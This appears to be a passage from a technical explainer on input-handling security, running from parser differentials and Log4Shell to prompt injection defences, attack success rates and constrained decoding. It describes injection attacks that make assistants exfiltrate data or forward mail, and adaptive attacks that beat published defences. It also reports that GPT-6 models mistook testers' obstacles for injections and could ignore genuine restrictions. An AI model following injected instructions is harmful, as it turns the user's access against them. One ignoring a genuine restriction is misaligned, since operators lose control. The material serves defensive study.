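Sassaman and colleagues drew two principles from this theory. The first is that an input format and its parser should have no more computing power than the task requires. They treat computing power as a privilege, like permission to delete files, because an attacker may be able to use whatever power the parser has. The second is that programs can exchange data securely only if the parsers at both ends perform equivalent computations, so a format should be simple enough for someone to check that they do.

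Momot and colleagues turned this into a working rule that input formats should be no more complex than a deterministic context-free language, and that parsers should be generated from a written grammar. Code that follows a grammar is also easier to review. Programmers understood a flaw in the Apache web server in 2002, but the same flaw remained for about ten more years in the Nginx web server, whose handwritten parser had 272 separate clauses for single characters. A paper at the 2026 LangSec workshop applied the same limit on complexity to messages between AI agents.

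The principle of equivalence conflicts with a much older rule of internet engineering. In his specification for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, Jon Postel advised programmers to "be liberal in what you accept from others". This helped early systems work together despite one another's mistakes. But two lenient programs may repair the same broken message into different valid ones.

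The bug counts do not fully support the theory. Momot and colleagues attributed none of the 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities to an input language above the deterministic context-free level. In that library at least, the vulnerabilities came from missing checks and lenient parsing, which a programmer can fix without knowing formal language theory. Ali and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, few developers had adopted LangSec, and that nobody had studied how usable its tools were.

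### One file, two readings

A parser differential occurs when two parsers interpret the same input differently. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith note that each parser may individually appear free of bugs, so the fault is hard to find by testing either one alone.

In 2009, Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Len Sassaman found many such cases in the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An authority checks who owns a web address and signs a certificate for it. The researchers examined a certificate that listed several addresses in the part meant for one. OpenSSL returned only the first, which could be an address that an attacker owned. Internet Explorer also accepted the certificate for two banks' addresses later in the list, and Firefox accepted it for any website.

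*PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) looked for differentials in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the instructions can call functions, including those that run commands on the computer. Python's documentation warns users never to load a pickle file from an untrusted source. People still share machine-learning models this way, including on Hugging Face, a website that hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026. The site runs scanners that try to warn users about malicious files.

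Python comes with three parsers for pickle. Two of them load files, and the third, `pickletools`, lists a file's instructions without running them. All the public scanners Applegate and Kellas knew of used `pickletools`, so an attacker could evade them with a file that `pickletools` failed to read but a loader accepted.

Pickle has no official specification, so Applegate and Kellas worked out a grammar by studying the three parsers. PickleFuzzer used this grammar to generate random pickle files of up to 20 instructions and fed each one to all three. It recorded a discrepancy whenever one parser reported an error and another did not, or when the two loaders finished with different data in memory. In a week of testing, more than 42 million files caused discrepancies. Only 13 of these discrepancies were distinct, and all 13 had appeared within the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with larger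 inputs found a fourteenth.

Four of the 14 could defeat the scanners. One of these involved how numbers are written in a file. Both loaders accepted hexadecimal (base-16) numbers, but `pickletools` accepted only decimal. Applegate and Kellas put a hexadecimal number in a test file that also contained a forbidden system command. The scanner they tried stopped at the number with an error and listed no infected files in its summary. Python loaded the same file and ran the command.

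The disagreement caused this failure only because the scanner's summary did not count an unreadable file as a threat. LangSec's rule is to reject any file the scanner cannot parse, which would have stopped this one even if nobody knew about the hexadecimal numbers. But it would also cause false alarms when harmless files trigger a bug in the scanner.

By the time Applegate and Kellas published their results, Python's developers had fixed six of the 14 discrepancies, including three of the four that affected scanners. The developers decided that some of the others weren't worth the extra checks. Without a specification, it was often unclear which parser was wrong. A researcher who spent about 60 hours reading the code also found 14 discrepancies, but only ten were the same, so there are at least 18.

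Scanning pickle files would still be difficult with perfect agreement, because each file is a program and a scanner has to predict what it will do.

### How valid input regained its power

YAML has some of pickle's power because a YAML file can attach a type to a value, and some loaders allow that type to be any class in the program. A class is a template for objects with their own data and functions, and the loader builds an object from it. This is convenient for a program that saves and reloads its own data.

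Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, exposed such a loader to the public. By default, Rails accepted XML from visitors but not YAML. XML marks up data with named tags, and a tag could state the type of its value. Rails would then convert the value to that type, such as turning the text "1" into a number. Insinuator's *Analysis of Rails XML Parameter Parsing Vulnerability* (2013) explained that the converters included one for YAML. A visitor could send valid XML with valid YAML inside it, and Rails would pass the YAML to the loader.

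The visitor could then create an object of any class in the application and fill in its internal data without going through the usual checks. One class represented finished SQL. Some of Rails's query functions copied that SQL into a query without escaping it, because they assumed that a visitor could send only ordinary values such as text and lists. In a test on the project-management program Redmine, Insinuator used this to read arbitrary database entries without logging in. Every version of Rails was vulnerable, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Ruby on Rails Action Pack framework insecurely typecasts YAML and Symbol XML* (2013). For sites that could not update but still needed XML, the Rails developers advised deleting the YAML converter.

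Eight years later, the logging library Log4j gained the same kind of surplus power. Log4j records what Java programs are doing, and thousands of software packages include it. Its configuration can contain lookups, short expressions that Log4j replaces with a value such as the current Java version. In July 2013, the project accepted a volunteer's patch for a new kind of lookup that could fetch an object from another server.

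Log4j performed lookups in the messages it logged as well as in its configuration. Programs constantly log text from strangers, such as the user name in a failed login. A stranger who put the new kind of lookup in that text could make Log4j load and run code from their own server. This vulnerability became known as Log4Shell.

The mistake resembles `printf(user_text)`, but the usual fix for that bug, writing the message as a constant and passing the user's text separately, would not have helped. Goers (2021), in *CVE-2021-44228*, the project's announcement of 10 December, warned that an attacker needed to control only a message *or its parameters*. The project first turned message lookups off by default and then removed them in version 2.16.0, according to Debian's *CVE-2021-44228*.

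The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from the flaw. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it had no authoritative data.

Apache Log4j's *Security* page warns that configurations can execute arbitrary code, and removing lookups from messages did not change that. The project generally does not count an attack as a vulnerability if the attacker must first be able to change the configuration, so Log4j's security depends on who can write the file. The project did fix one such attack, in which a setting for storing logs in a database could fetch and run code from elsewhere.

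### Ordinary fields that hold commands

A configuration file can gain this power without any unusual feature of its format. Suppose that the deployment program's owner wants to run something after each deployment, and adds a field for it:

```
"after_deploy": "echo Finished"
```

The value is a shell command that prints the word "Finished". The schema can limit the string to 100 characters, but that still allows about 10^198 values, even with only printable ASCII characters. The validator checks that the value is text of an acceptable length. The shell then parses the same text as a program and runs it with all the permissions of the account it runs under.

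Fields like this are common. A package's `package.json` file can specify a command that npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, runs when someone installs the package. In the editor Visual Studio Code, a task file can start a command when someone opens a project folder, although the editor first asks whether the user trusts the folder's authors. In both cases, the file can be valid JSON and match its schema.

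Momot and colleagues warn about this gap between a simple syntax and a powerful meaning. The deployment file is as easy to parse as before, but one of its values is now written in a full programming language, and no checker can correctly identify every malicious program. The owner could restore the bound by replacing the command with an `enum` of two actions, `none` and `notify`, and implementing them in the deployment program. The file would then have 96 possible meanings, but adding a third action would again take a programmer.

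### The objection from harmful but valid input

These cases support the common objection that LangSec secures the form of an input but barely addresses what a valid input does. Sassaman and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a provably correct parser greatly reduces what an attacker can reach but "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable".

Ali and colleagues give the LangSec reply that a grammar is wrong if it admits harmful input. Its designers should either narrow it to the input the program handles safely or change the program to handle the rest. The company that has to keep its data in Europe could narrow its schema by deleting three of the four regions, which would leave 12 valid files, none of which breaks the contract.

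Narrowing a grammar can also remove features that people need. Ali and colleagues describe an attack on signed PDF documents that works because PDF allows some changes after signing. The attacker prepares a document, gets someone to sign it, and then adds a change that makes the page display different text. The PDF viewer still shows the signature as valid. Rejecting every document with later changes, other than further signatures, would stop the attack, but it would also prevent people from filling in a form that a manager had already approved.

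In other cases, harmless and harmful requests can be identical. A 100 percent discount may be a replacement for a faulty product or a theft by an employee. No grammar can separate the two, so the shop has to check something else, such as whether the employee has permission to give goods away. Ali and colleagues therefore recommend using LangSec alongside other defences.

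## Language models that take instructions and data in one text, from 2022

The LangSec approach is to write a grammar for a program's input, but nobody has one for bug reports or job applications. For decades, most programs stored such text for people to read. That began to change in 2020, when OpenAI gave outside developers access to its language model GPT-3. A program could now send GPT-3 a bug report with a request to summarise it, and use the reply. The program joined the request and the report into a single text, much as carelessly written websites had joined a visitor's name to a database query.

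### Two texts become one list of numbers

Call the programmer's trusted prompt *p* and the data from outside *d*:

```
p   Summarise this bug report in one sentence.
d   The release notes have no haiku.
```

A tokeniser, which is ordinary code, splits the joined text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. With invented numbers, the result looks like this:

```
p           412 88 1907 2250 31 640 975 13
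d           302 5118 940 77 61 8804 13
p then d    412 88 1907 2250 31 640 975 13 302 5118 940 77 61 8804 13
```

The model then looks up each number in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding) for every token. Both full stops have the number 13, so both get the same vector, although the programmer typed one and a stranger typed the other. The vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, every position takes in information from the positions before it, in proportions that the model calculates from the vectors. At the last position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

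The model computes F(p ‖ d), where F is this whole calculation and ‖ means "followed by". F has one input, which does not record where p stopped. If the programmer had written only "Summarise this bug report" and the stranger had supplied everything after it, the joined list would be the same, and so would the result. In general, if p ‖ d = p′ ‖ d′, then F(p ‖ d) = F(p′ ‖ d′), and no amount of training can make F treat the two cases differently. A parameterised query, by contrast, has two inputs, and the database parses the first without using the second.

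The programmer can't make F ignore d, because a summary has to depend on the report. In the login query, the PIN also affects the result, but only through a comparison that the programmer wrote. For the bug report, the programmer wants the reply to depend on the report's information about the software, not on any directions it contains. Nobody has formally defined that difference. A good bug report often contains many directions, such as "click Save twice", and a good summary may repeat them. An agent that has to reproduce the bug should follow them.

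### Markers between the speakers

Chat programs add role markers to the text. These are reserved tokens that show where the operator's instructions, the user's message or a tool's result begins. Say that the ordinary vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, that 50001 opens the operator's instructions, and that 50002 opens outside data:

```
50001 412 88 1907 2250 31 640 975 13 50002 302 5118 940 77 61 8804 13
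```

A well-written harness inserts these two numbers itself and never lets the tokeniser produce them from any text. If a bug report contains the characters that stand for a marker in the developers' documentation, the tokeniser turns them into several ordinary tokens. The list now records the boundary, which any program can find by looking for 50002. Moving the boundary changes the list, so the earlier argument no longer applies.

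This part is only as dependable as the code that does it. If a harness joins all the text before running a tokeniser that recognises markers, the tokeniser will treat a marker typed by a stranger as a real one, much as an apostrophe in a name could end the quoted text in a SQL query.

Even a perfectly placed marker only adds one more vector to the model's input. Unlike a database, which has separate code for parameters, a language model has none for outside data. The marker's influence on the reply depends on the model's weights, the numbers its developers adjusted during training. If they trained it on enough conversations in which the reply followed the operator and not the data, it will usually do the same in new conversations, but nothing stops the calculation when the reply follows the data instead.

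### How the problem got its name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3 to Twitter. Goodside had asked for a French translation of an English sentence, but the sentence was an instruction to forget the translation and output a boast. GPT-3 output the boast. It did so again when a longer prompt included a warning that the text might contain instructions meant to trick the model.

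Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack the next day, after SQL injection. He hoped for a similar fix, with programs sending GPT-3 the instructions and the data as separate parameters. Niel Thiart, another programmer, pointed out that OpenAI already offered a text-editing model that took an instruction and an input separately, but injection through the input still worked. Separate parameters don't protect against injection if the service's model still has to learn which one to obey. In April 2023 Willison added that parameterised prompts looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

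Goodside also tried a form of escaping in which the prompt quoted the English sentence as a JSON string, and GPT-3 translated the hostile sentence correctly. Brian Mastenbrook then got past this with text that imitated the end of one translation and the start of another. This was possible because GPT-3 infers where a string probably ends instead of applying exact rules as a JSON parser does.

Some people suggested using a second model to check for injections. Marco Buono showed that the attacker's text could also include instructions for the second model. In Buono's example, the second model failed to flag the injection.

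The first well-known prompt injection attack was on a recruitment company's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to tweets about remote work. Strangers got the bot to reveal its instructions and to announce that "we will overthrow the president" if he did not support remote work. The bot could do nothing except post under the company's name. Willison (2022) wrote on 16 September, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, had no reliable remedy.

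### Text that a program fetches

In the early cases, the attacker sent the text straight to the program. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, described a less direct route through programs that fetch documents to help answer a question. An attacker puts text on a web page. Later, a user asks an assistant about something harmless, the software around the model fetches the page, and the attacker's text enters the context along with the user's question. This became known as indirect prompt injection.

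The researchers demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's search assistant, Bing Chat, and on programs they built with GPT-4. In one demonstration, text hidden in a page made Bing Chat try to persuade the user to give their real name and then follow a link that would send the name to the attacker. In another, an email assistant that read a hostile message forwarded it to the user's contacts, as the Melissa virus had done in 1999. The researchers did not measure how often such attacks would happen.

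Indirect injection makes the user a victim and gives the attacker the user's access. An attacker who writes to the Twitter bot can only post as the company, but one who puts instructions in a web page could reach the email, files and accounts of every user whose assistant reads it.

### A deputy that anyone can confuse

Willison's comparison of prompt injection to SQL injection became common among security engineers. In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fully fixed. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection, but defences that mark the data for a language model, or train the model to give it less weight, try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

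David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, which also held the computer's billing records. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the records. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, for example by having the compiler use the user's permissions to write the user's file. David C argues that a language model stays confusable whatever its developers do, so they should assume that an attacker may get direct use of every tool the model has. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, it should perhaps not use a language model for that job.

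The model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and its learned distinction sometimes fails. The model can act as a confused deputy only if the surrounding system gives it authority that the attacker lacks while it reads the attacker's text, and the harness carries out the calls it requests.

If the bug-report program only displays the summary to an engineer, a stranger who writes a hostile report can make the summary false but cannot delete anything. If the same model has a command line, the report might lead it to delete the project. The model is equally easy to confuse in both programs, so the difference in damage comes entirely from the system around it. Designers can change that system, for instance by having one model read the report and another use the tools.

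Even if the recruiter's model has no tools, the hidden sentence in the job applicant's CV can still do harm by causing a false answer. Permissions would not help much, because the recruiter wants the model to recommend applicants. The recruiter can only check the recommendation or give it less weight.

The fact that a model only predicts tokens does not by itself show that the problem can never be fixed. Such a model could, in principle, ignore every instruction in the data it reads, but engineers have no way to prove that a particular model does this for every possible text. David C writes only that a complete fix may never come. For a designer who has to release a product this year, it makes little difference whether such a proof is impossible or just hasn't been found.

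### Teaching a model who outranks whom

Model developers have meanwhile tried to strengthen the learned distinction between instructions and data. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the sources of text in a conversation, with the operator's instructions first, the user's messages second, and text from tools and web pages last.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions agreed: they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different ranks and trained the model to produce the whole poem. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, and they trained the model to reply as though it had never seen the lower one. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting. That suits a program that summarises pages, but an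 agent that has to follow the steps in a bug report needs an exception.

The trained model's defence against attempts to extract the operator's instructions improved by 63 percent. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model break its developer's rules, improved by more than 30 percent, although the training had not included any. However, the model also refused or ignored more of the harmless requests that the researchers had written to look like attacks.

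Chen, Piet and colleagues combined training with reserved delimiters in *StruQ* (2024). Before the model reads the input, a small program puts the prompt and the data into separate sections, marks each with reserved tokens, and deletes any such tokens from the data. The researchers trained the model on a public collection of instructions and answers. In part of the collection, they planted a second instruction in the data and left the answer to the original instruction unchanged, so that the model learned to follow instructions only from the prompt section.

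The StruQ paper reports tests on two small models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The injections asked for a particular word, and an attack succeeded if the model produced it. Handwritten attacks succeeded against StruQ less than 2 percent of the time. An automated attack with access to Llama's weights succeeded in 97 percent of cases against the undefended model and 58 percent against StruQ.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) keeps the delimiters and changes the training. Each example contains an input with an injection, a good answer that follows the prompt, and a bad answer that follows the injection. Training raises the ratio of the good answer's probability to the bad answer's above its starting value. StruQ trains the model only on good answers, while SecAlign also makes a specific wrong answer less likely. In the researchers' tests, even attacks much more sophisticated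 than those in the training examples succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

ASIDE, which Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues published in 2025, changes the vectors that represent data tokens as they enter the model. It splits the numbers in each vector into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors, so a full stop in a stranger's data has a different vector from one in the programmer's instructions. Because rotation loses no information, the model can still learn to read the data.

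The researchers trained ASIDE models on ordinary instructions and answers that included no attacks. To measure how well a model separates instructions from data, they placed a small extra task with an easily recognised answer sometimes in the instructions and sometimes in the data. A model separates the two if it performs the task only when it appears in the instructions. ASIDE models did this more often than ordinary models with the same training, remained about as useful, and resisted injection better.

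ASIDE gives the model an inherent distinction between instructions and data. Every data token carries a rotation that marks its origin, and an attacker can't remove it. Later layers still mix information from both kinds of token, though, and how much the rotation affects the model's behavior again depends on training.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers usually tested these defences with attacks written beforehand, but a real attacker can study the defence first and change the attack when it fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) let attackers do both in a test of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including StruQ and a later version of SecAlign. Other defences in the test repeated the operator's instruction after the data or used a separate model to detect attacks.

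The study used automated attackers that adapted to each defence, and a prize contest that drew more than 500 people. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences, though most of the original publications had reported success rates close to zero. The human contestants did better than the automated attackers, and together they beat every defence they faced.

Some of the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* had advantages that a stranger with a web page would lack, such as large numbers of attempts and the model's reply to each. But many attackers can get something close to this by practising in private on a commercial assistant or an open model. The defences were still of some use, because they stopped the easier attacks. The study shows that an attack's success rate depends on both the model and the attacker, so a test with old attacks gives the rate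 only for an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defences.

### One percent, a hundred times

Suppose that each attempt to inject a model succeeds with probability *q*, and that the attempts are independent. All of *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability

```
1 − (1 − q)^n
```

If *q* is 1 percent, a single attempt will probably fail, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The chance reaches 50 percent after 69 attempts.

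| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model is made ten times harder to attack, this attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which may be little extra work if a program writes them. Against a parameterised query, *q* is zero however often the attacker tries, provided that the database's own code is correct.

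Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan, which tested Anthropic's model with very strong attacks. The last column of this table shows what independent attempts at the same starting rate would produce:

| Attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
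| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured figures rise more slowly, probably because the average combines easy and hard cases. Suppose attacks succeed 2 percent of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 1 percent, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 43 percent of the scenarios, rather than the 63 percent expected if every scenario had a 1 percent rate. A defender can't rely on this slower rise, because an attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts, and an attacker with a choice of targets will pick an easy one.

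An attacker can also make many attempts in parallel with text written only once. If 10,000 agents read the same web page and its hidden text works 1 percent of the time, about 100 of them will follow it.

David C advises operators to log tool calls and investigate the ones that fail, since an attacker will probably need to refine the attack, and failed attempts can expose them. This works if the attacker practises on the operator's own system, but it can't detect practice on a private copy of the same model.

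### Scores from the 2026 system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. In 2026, some cards gave separate attack success rates for different uses and for repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported the figures from Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on. A buyer who saw only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model operate a computer this way.

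Results improved quickly. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July, reported no successful attacks on a web-browsing agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. About eight months earlier, attackers with only ten attempts had succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a third of Gray Swan's cases, although the two tests may have used different attacks.

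Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a model that failed against 2.3 percent of such attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all. Real attackers do not choose their attacks at random, so their success rate could be higher.

OpenAI tested whether its October models, GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free users, kept to the ranking of instructions and whether they resisted indirect injection. Sol resisted 99.99 percent of attacks on the ranking and 97.13 percent of indirect injections, and Luna resisted 99.79 and 95.80 percent, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The indirect injection scores matter more for an agent that reads web pages. If attempts were independent,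 an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one of 24 indirect injections past Sol.

The Decoder reported that in Gray Swan's comparison from the time of Opus 4.5, attack success rates went as high as 92 percent for rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The success of an attack may depend as much on the attacker's effort as on the model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, using indirect-injection scenarios that human testers had also attempted. It reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 percent. A card based only on the human results would have made GPT-5.1 look fairly safe. Human contestants had still done better than automated attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so a score based on human testing can go out of date as automated attackers improve, even if the model stays the same.

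OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train the GPT-6 models, which probably explains part of their high scores. The models also learned to suspect attacks where there were none. 鲍 reported that they sometimes mistook an obstacle set by OpenAI's testers for a prompt injection. An agent that makes this mistake in real use could ignore a genuine restriction.

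## Forcing a model's output to fit a schema, from 2023

Ordinary code can guarantee the form of a language model's output, even though nobody can guarantee how the model will interpret a hostile text. For example, a model could read the three English sentences about deployment and output a JSON file that fits the deployment schema, so the deployment program would again be reading JSON.

### Asking for JSON and trying again

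The simplest way to get JSON from a model is to describe the format in the prompt, run a parser on the reply, and ask again if the parser reports an error. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that an earlier version of GPT-4 followed complex schemas less than 40 percent of the time. At that rate, a program needs more than 2.5 attempts on average to get a valid reply, assuming the attempts are independent.

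OpenAI's JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but not that it matches a schema, so `"retries": "banana"` can still get through. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* recommends using a validation library with JSON mode and possibly retrying the request.

Retrying is safe for the receiving program if it validates every reply before acting on it. However, retries add delay and cost, and they may all fail. Constrained decoding avoids failed attempts by preventing the model from generating invalid output.

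### Blocking the tokens that would break the schema

Constrained decoding leaves the model alone and changes the step at which software picks the next token. The software first compiles the schema into an automaton, a machine whose state records how far the output has got. It then repeats this loop:

```
find the tokens allowed in the automaton's current state
run the model to get a probability for every token
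set the probability of every other token to 0
divide the remaining probabilities by their sum
pick a token at random using the new probabilities
append it to the output and advance the automaton
```

The loop stops when the software picks the end-of-output token, which is allowed only once the output is complete.

A token is allowed if the output could still be completed after it. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines this formally. Let δ*(*q*, *w*) be the state that the automaton reaches from state *q* after reading all the characters of token *w*. A state is live if some path leads from it to a complete, valid output. Then

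```
allowed(q) = { w : δ*(q, w) is live }
```

In the `region` field, `eu-` is allowed because `west` can follow it. The token `eu-c` is not, because no permitted region begins that way.

Now suppose that the model is translating "retry it up to three times" and the output so far is `{"retries": `. Four tokens have a realistic chance of coming next:

| Token | Model's probability | Allowed | New probability |
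|---|---|---|---|
| `3` | 0.50 | yes | 0.83 |
| `"` | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| `2` | 0.10 | yes | 0.17 |
| `900` | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The software excludes the quotation mark, which would begin a string, and 900, which is above the maximum. The two remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.60, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.60 and picks between them. Both fit the schema, so checking against it can't show whether the owner meant three retries or two, for three attempts in all.

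A model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, and checking each one at every step would be slow. Willard and Louf's *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) avoids this with a precomputed index of the tokens allowed in each state. Building the index requires testing tokens from every state, because a token can start or stop anywhere in the format. For example, a single token may contain both the digit 3 and the comma after it.

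For a schema with unlimited nesting, the automaton needs a stack, and the allowed tokens may depend on the stack's contents, so an index by state is not enough. XGrammar, a widely used program for constrained decoding, sorts most tokens in advance into those a state always accepts and those it always rejects. During generation, it has to check only the few that depend on the stack.

Constraining an agent's output is more complicated, because agents mix free text with tool calls and each tool has its own schema. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it outputs the tag that opens a call to a particular tool, then applies that tool's schema until the call ends. In the paper's tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, this came within 6 percent of the speed of unconstrained output.

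### An error that never appears

Constrained decoding can hide a mistake that a parser would report to the owner, because its output always fits the schema. Suppose the owner asks in prose for `eu-central`, a region the deployment program does not support. The parser would reject this value in a hand-written file, but a model that can output only the four regions listed in the schema will output one of them instead.

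Which one it outputs depends on the method. Say that the model begins with `eu` 80 percent of the time and with `us` 20 percent. After `eu`, it continues with `-central` 95 percent of the time and `-west` 5 percent, and after `us` it always continues with `-east`. Its unconstrained outputs are then:

| Output | Probability | Share if the program retries until valid | Share with constrained decoding |
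|---|---|---|---|
| `eu-central` | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| `eu-west` | 0.04 | 17% | 80% |
| `us-east` | 0.20 | 83% | 20% |

Retrying discards whole outputs, so the valid ones keep their ratio of 0.04 to 0.20. Constrained decoding blocks `-central` only after `eu` has been chosen, which leaves only `-west`. The result here is closer to what the owner wanted, but only by luck. Retrying at least leaves a failed attempt in the log, and a program could be written to stop and show it to the owner.

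The same effect can damage a correct answer. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which the right answer is 89000 and the model would have written "89,000". The schema blocks the comma, the model continues with another zero, and the program receives 890000, which is a valid integer.

Designers can restore some of the parser's ability to reject input by adding a value such as `unsupported` to the list of regions. The model can then output that value when no listed region fits, though nothing forces it to.

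### Six frameworks and 10,000 schemas

Constrained decoding guarantees a valid output only if the software implements the schema correctly. JSONSchemaBench is a collection of almost 10,000 schemas from real projects, including tool definitions and Kubernetes configuration. Geng and colleagues used it to compare four open-source frameworks and the services of OpenAI and Google. For each schema, they recorded whether the framework accepted it and whether one generated output complied with it. The table gives the share of schemas that passed both tests:

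| Framework | Tool calls | Kubernetes | Hard schemas from GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without constraints | 90% | 56% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 91% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 76% | 39% |
| Outlines | 95% | 57% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 7% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 21% | 9% |
| Google Gemini | 86% | under 1% | under 1% |

The open-source frameworks all ran the same small Llama model, while OpenAI and Google ran their own models, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

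The low scores have different causes, and some matter more for security than others. OpenAI accepted only 21 percent of the Kubernetes schemas, but every output it generated for those complied. When a schema is refused, the programmer gets an error and can simplify the schema. Outlines mostly timed out. The dangerous failure is accepting a schema and then allowing output that violates it. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid value in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one.

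The receiving program should therefore still validate the output, which takes very little time. OpenAI advertises that programmers have "no need to validate", but Google's *Structured outputs* tells them to always validate values in their own application.

Constraints can also affect the quality of the answers. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format restrictions made models worse at reasoning, but Geng and colleagues later found small improvements. On a set of arithmetic problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 80.1 percent correct to between 81.6 and 83.8 percent, depending on the framework. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) also found consistent gains when the prompt and the format stayed the same. However, in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints lowered the first-attempt accuracy of one large model, Hermes 4 405B, from 92.5 percent to 35 percent,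 although it recovered fully after rounds of repair. A team that adopts constrained decoding should test it on the model it plans to use.

### Support in late 2026

The benchmark's figures for the commercial services are out of date. Google has since added support for number ranges and recursive schemas, according to *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Anthropic's schema feature was still in public beta in November 2025 and is now a standard part of its service.

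OpenAI and Google both support every keyword in the deployment schema from the start of this subject. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists `minimum` and `maximum` as unsupported, so a request with that schema returns an error. The programmer can allow the same six values by listing 0 to 5 in an `enum`.

Anthropic also documents cases where the output can break the schema. The model may refuse the request, and the refusal takes precedence over the schema, or the reply may reach its length limit before it is complete. The service also does not guarantee the capitalisation of `enum` values, so a program that compares them exactly could fail to recognise a value that the service accepts. This mismatch is a small parser differential between the provider and its customer.

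The schema also affects the model directly. Anthropic adds an explanation of the required format to the context, and Google notes that field descriptions help guide the model. An outsider who supplies the schema can therefore use it to steer the model, as work on structured output found in 2025.

### A CV screener with two possible answers

Suppose the recruiter whose model reads job applications restricts its output to one field with two values, `approve` and `reject`. An applicant who gains complete control of the model can't make it write an abusive email or disclose another applicant's CV, because neither is a possible output. For the same reason, some designers let only restricted values pass from a model that reads untrusted text to one that has tools.

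But the applicant wanted `approve`, which the schema allows. The program that receives it has a proper parser again, which can check that the value is one of the two permitted words, but not whether the applicant's experience or the hidden sentence produced it.

The restriction can also suppress a warning. Suppose the model detects the hidden sentence and, without the schema, would begin its reply with an objection 90 percent of the time, with `approve` 7 percent and with `reject` 3 percent. The schema blocks the objection, so the probabilities become 70 percent for `approve` and 30 percent for `reject`. A third value, `needs_review`, would let the model flag the input as suspicious.

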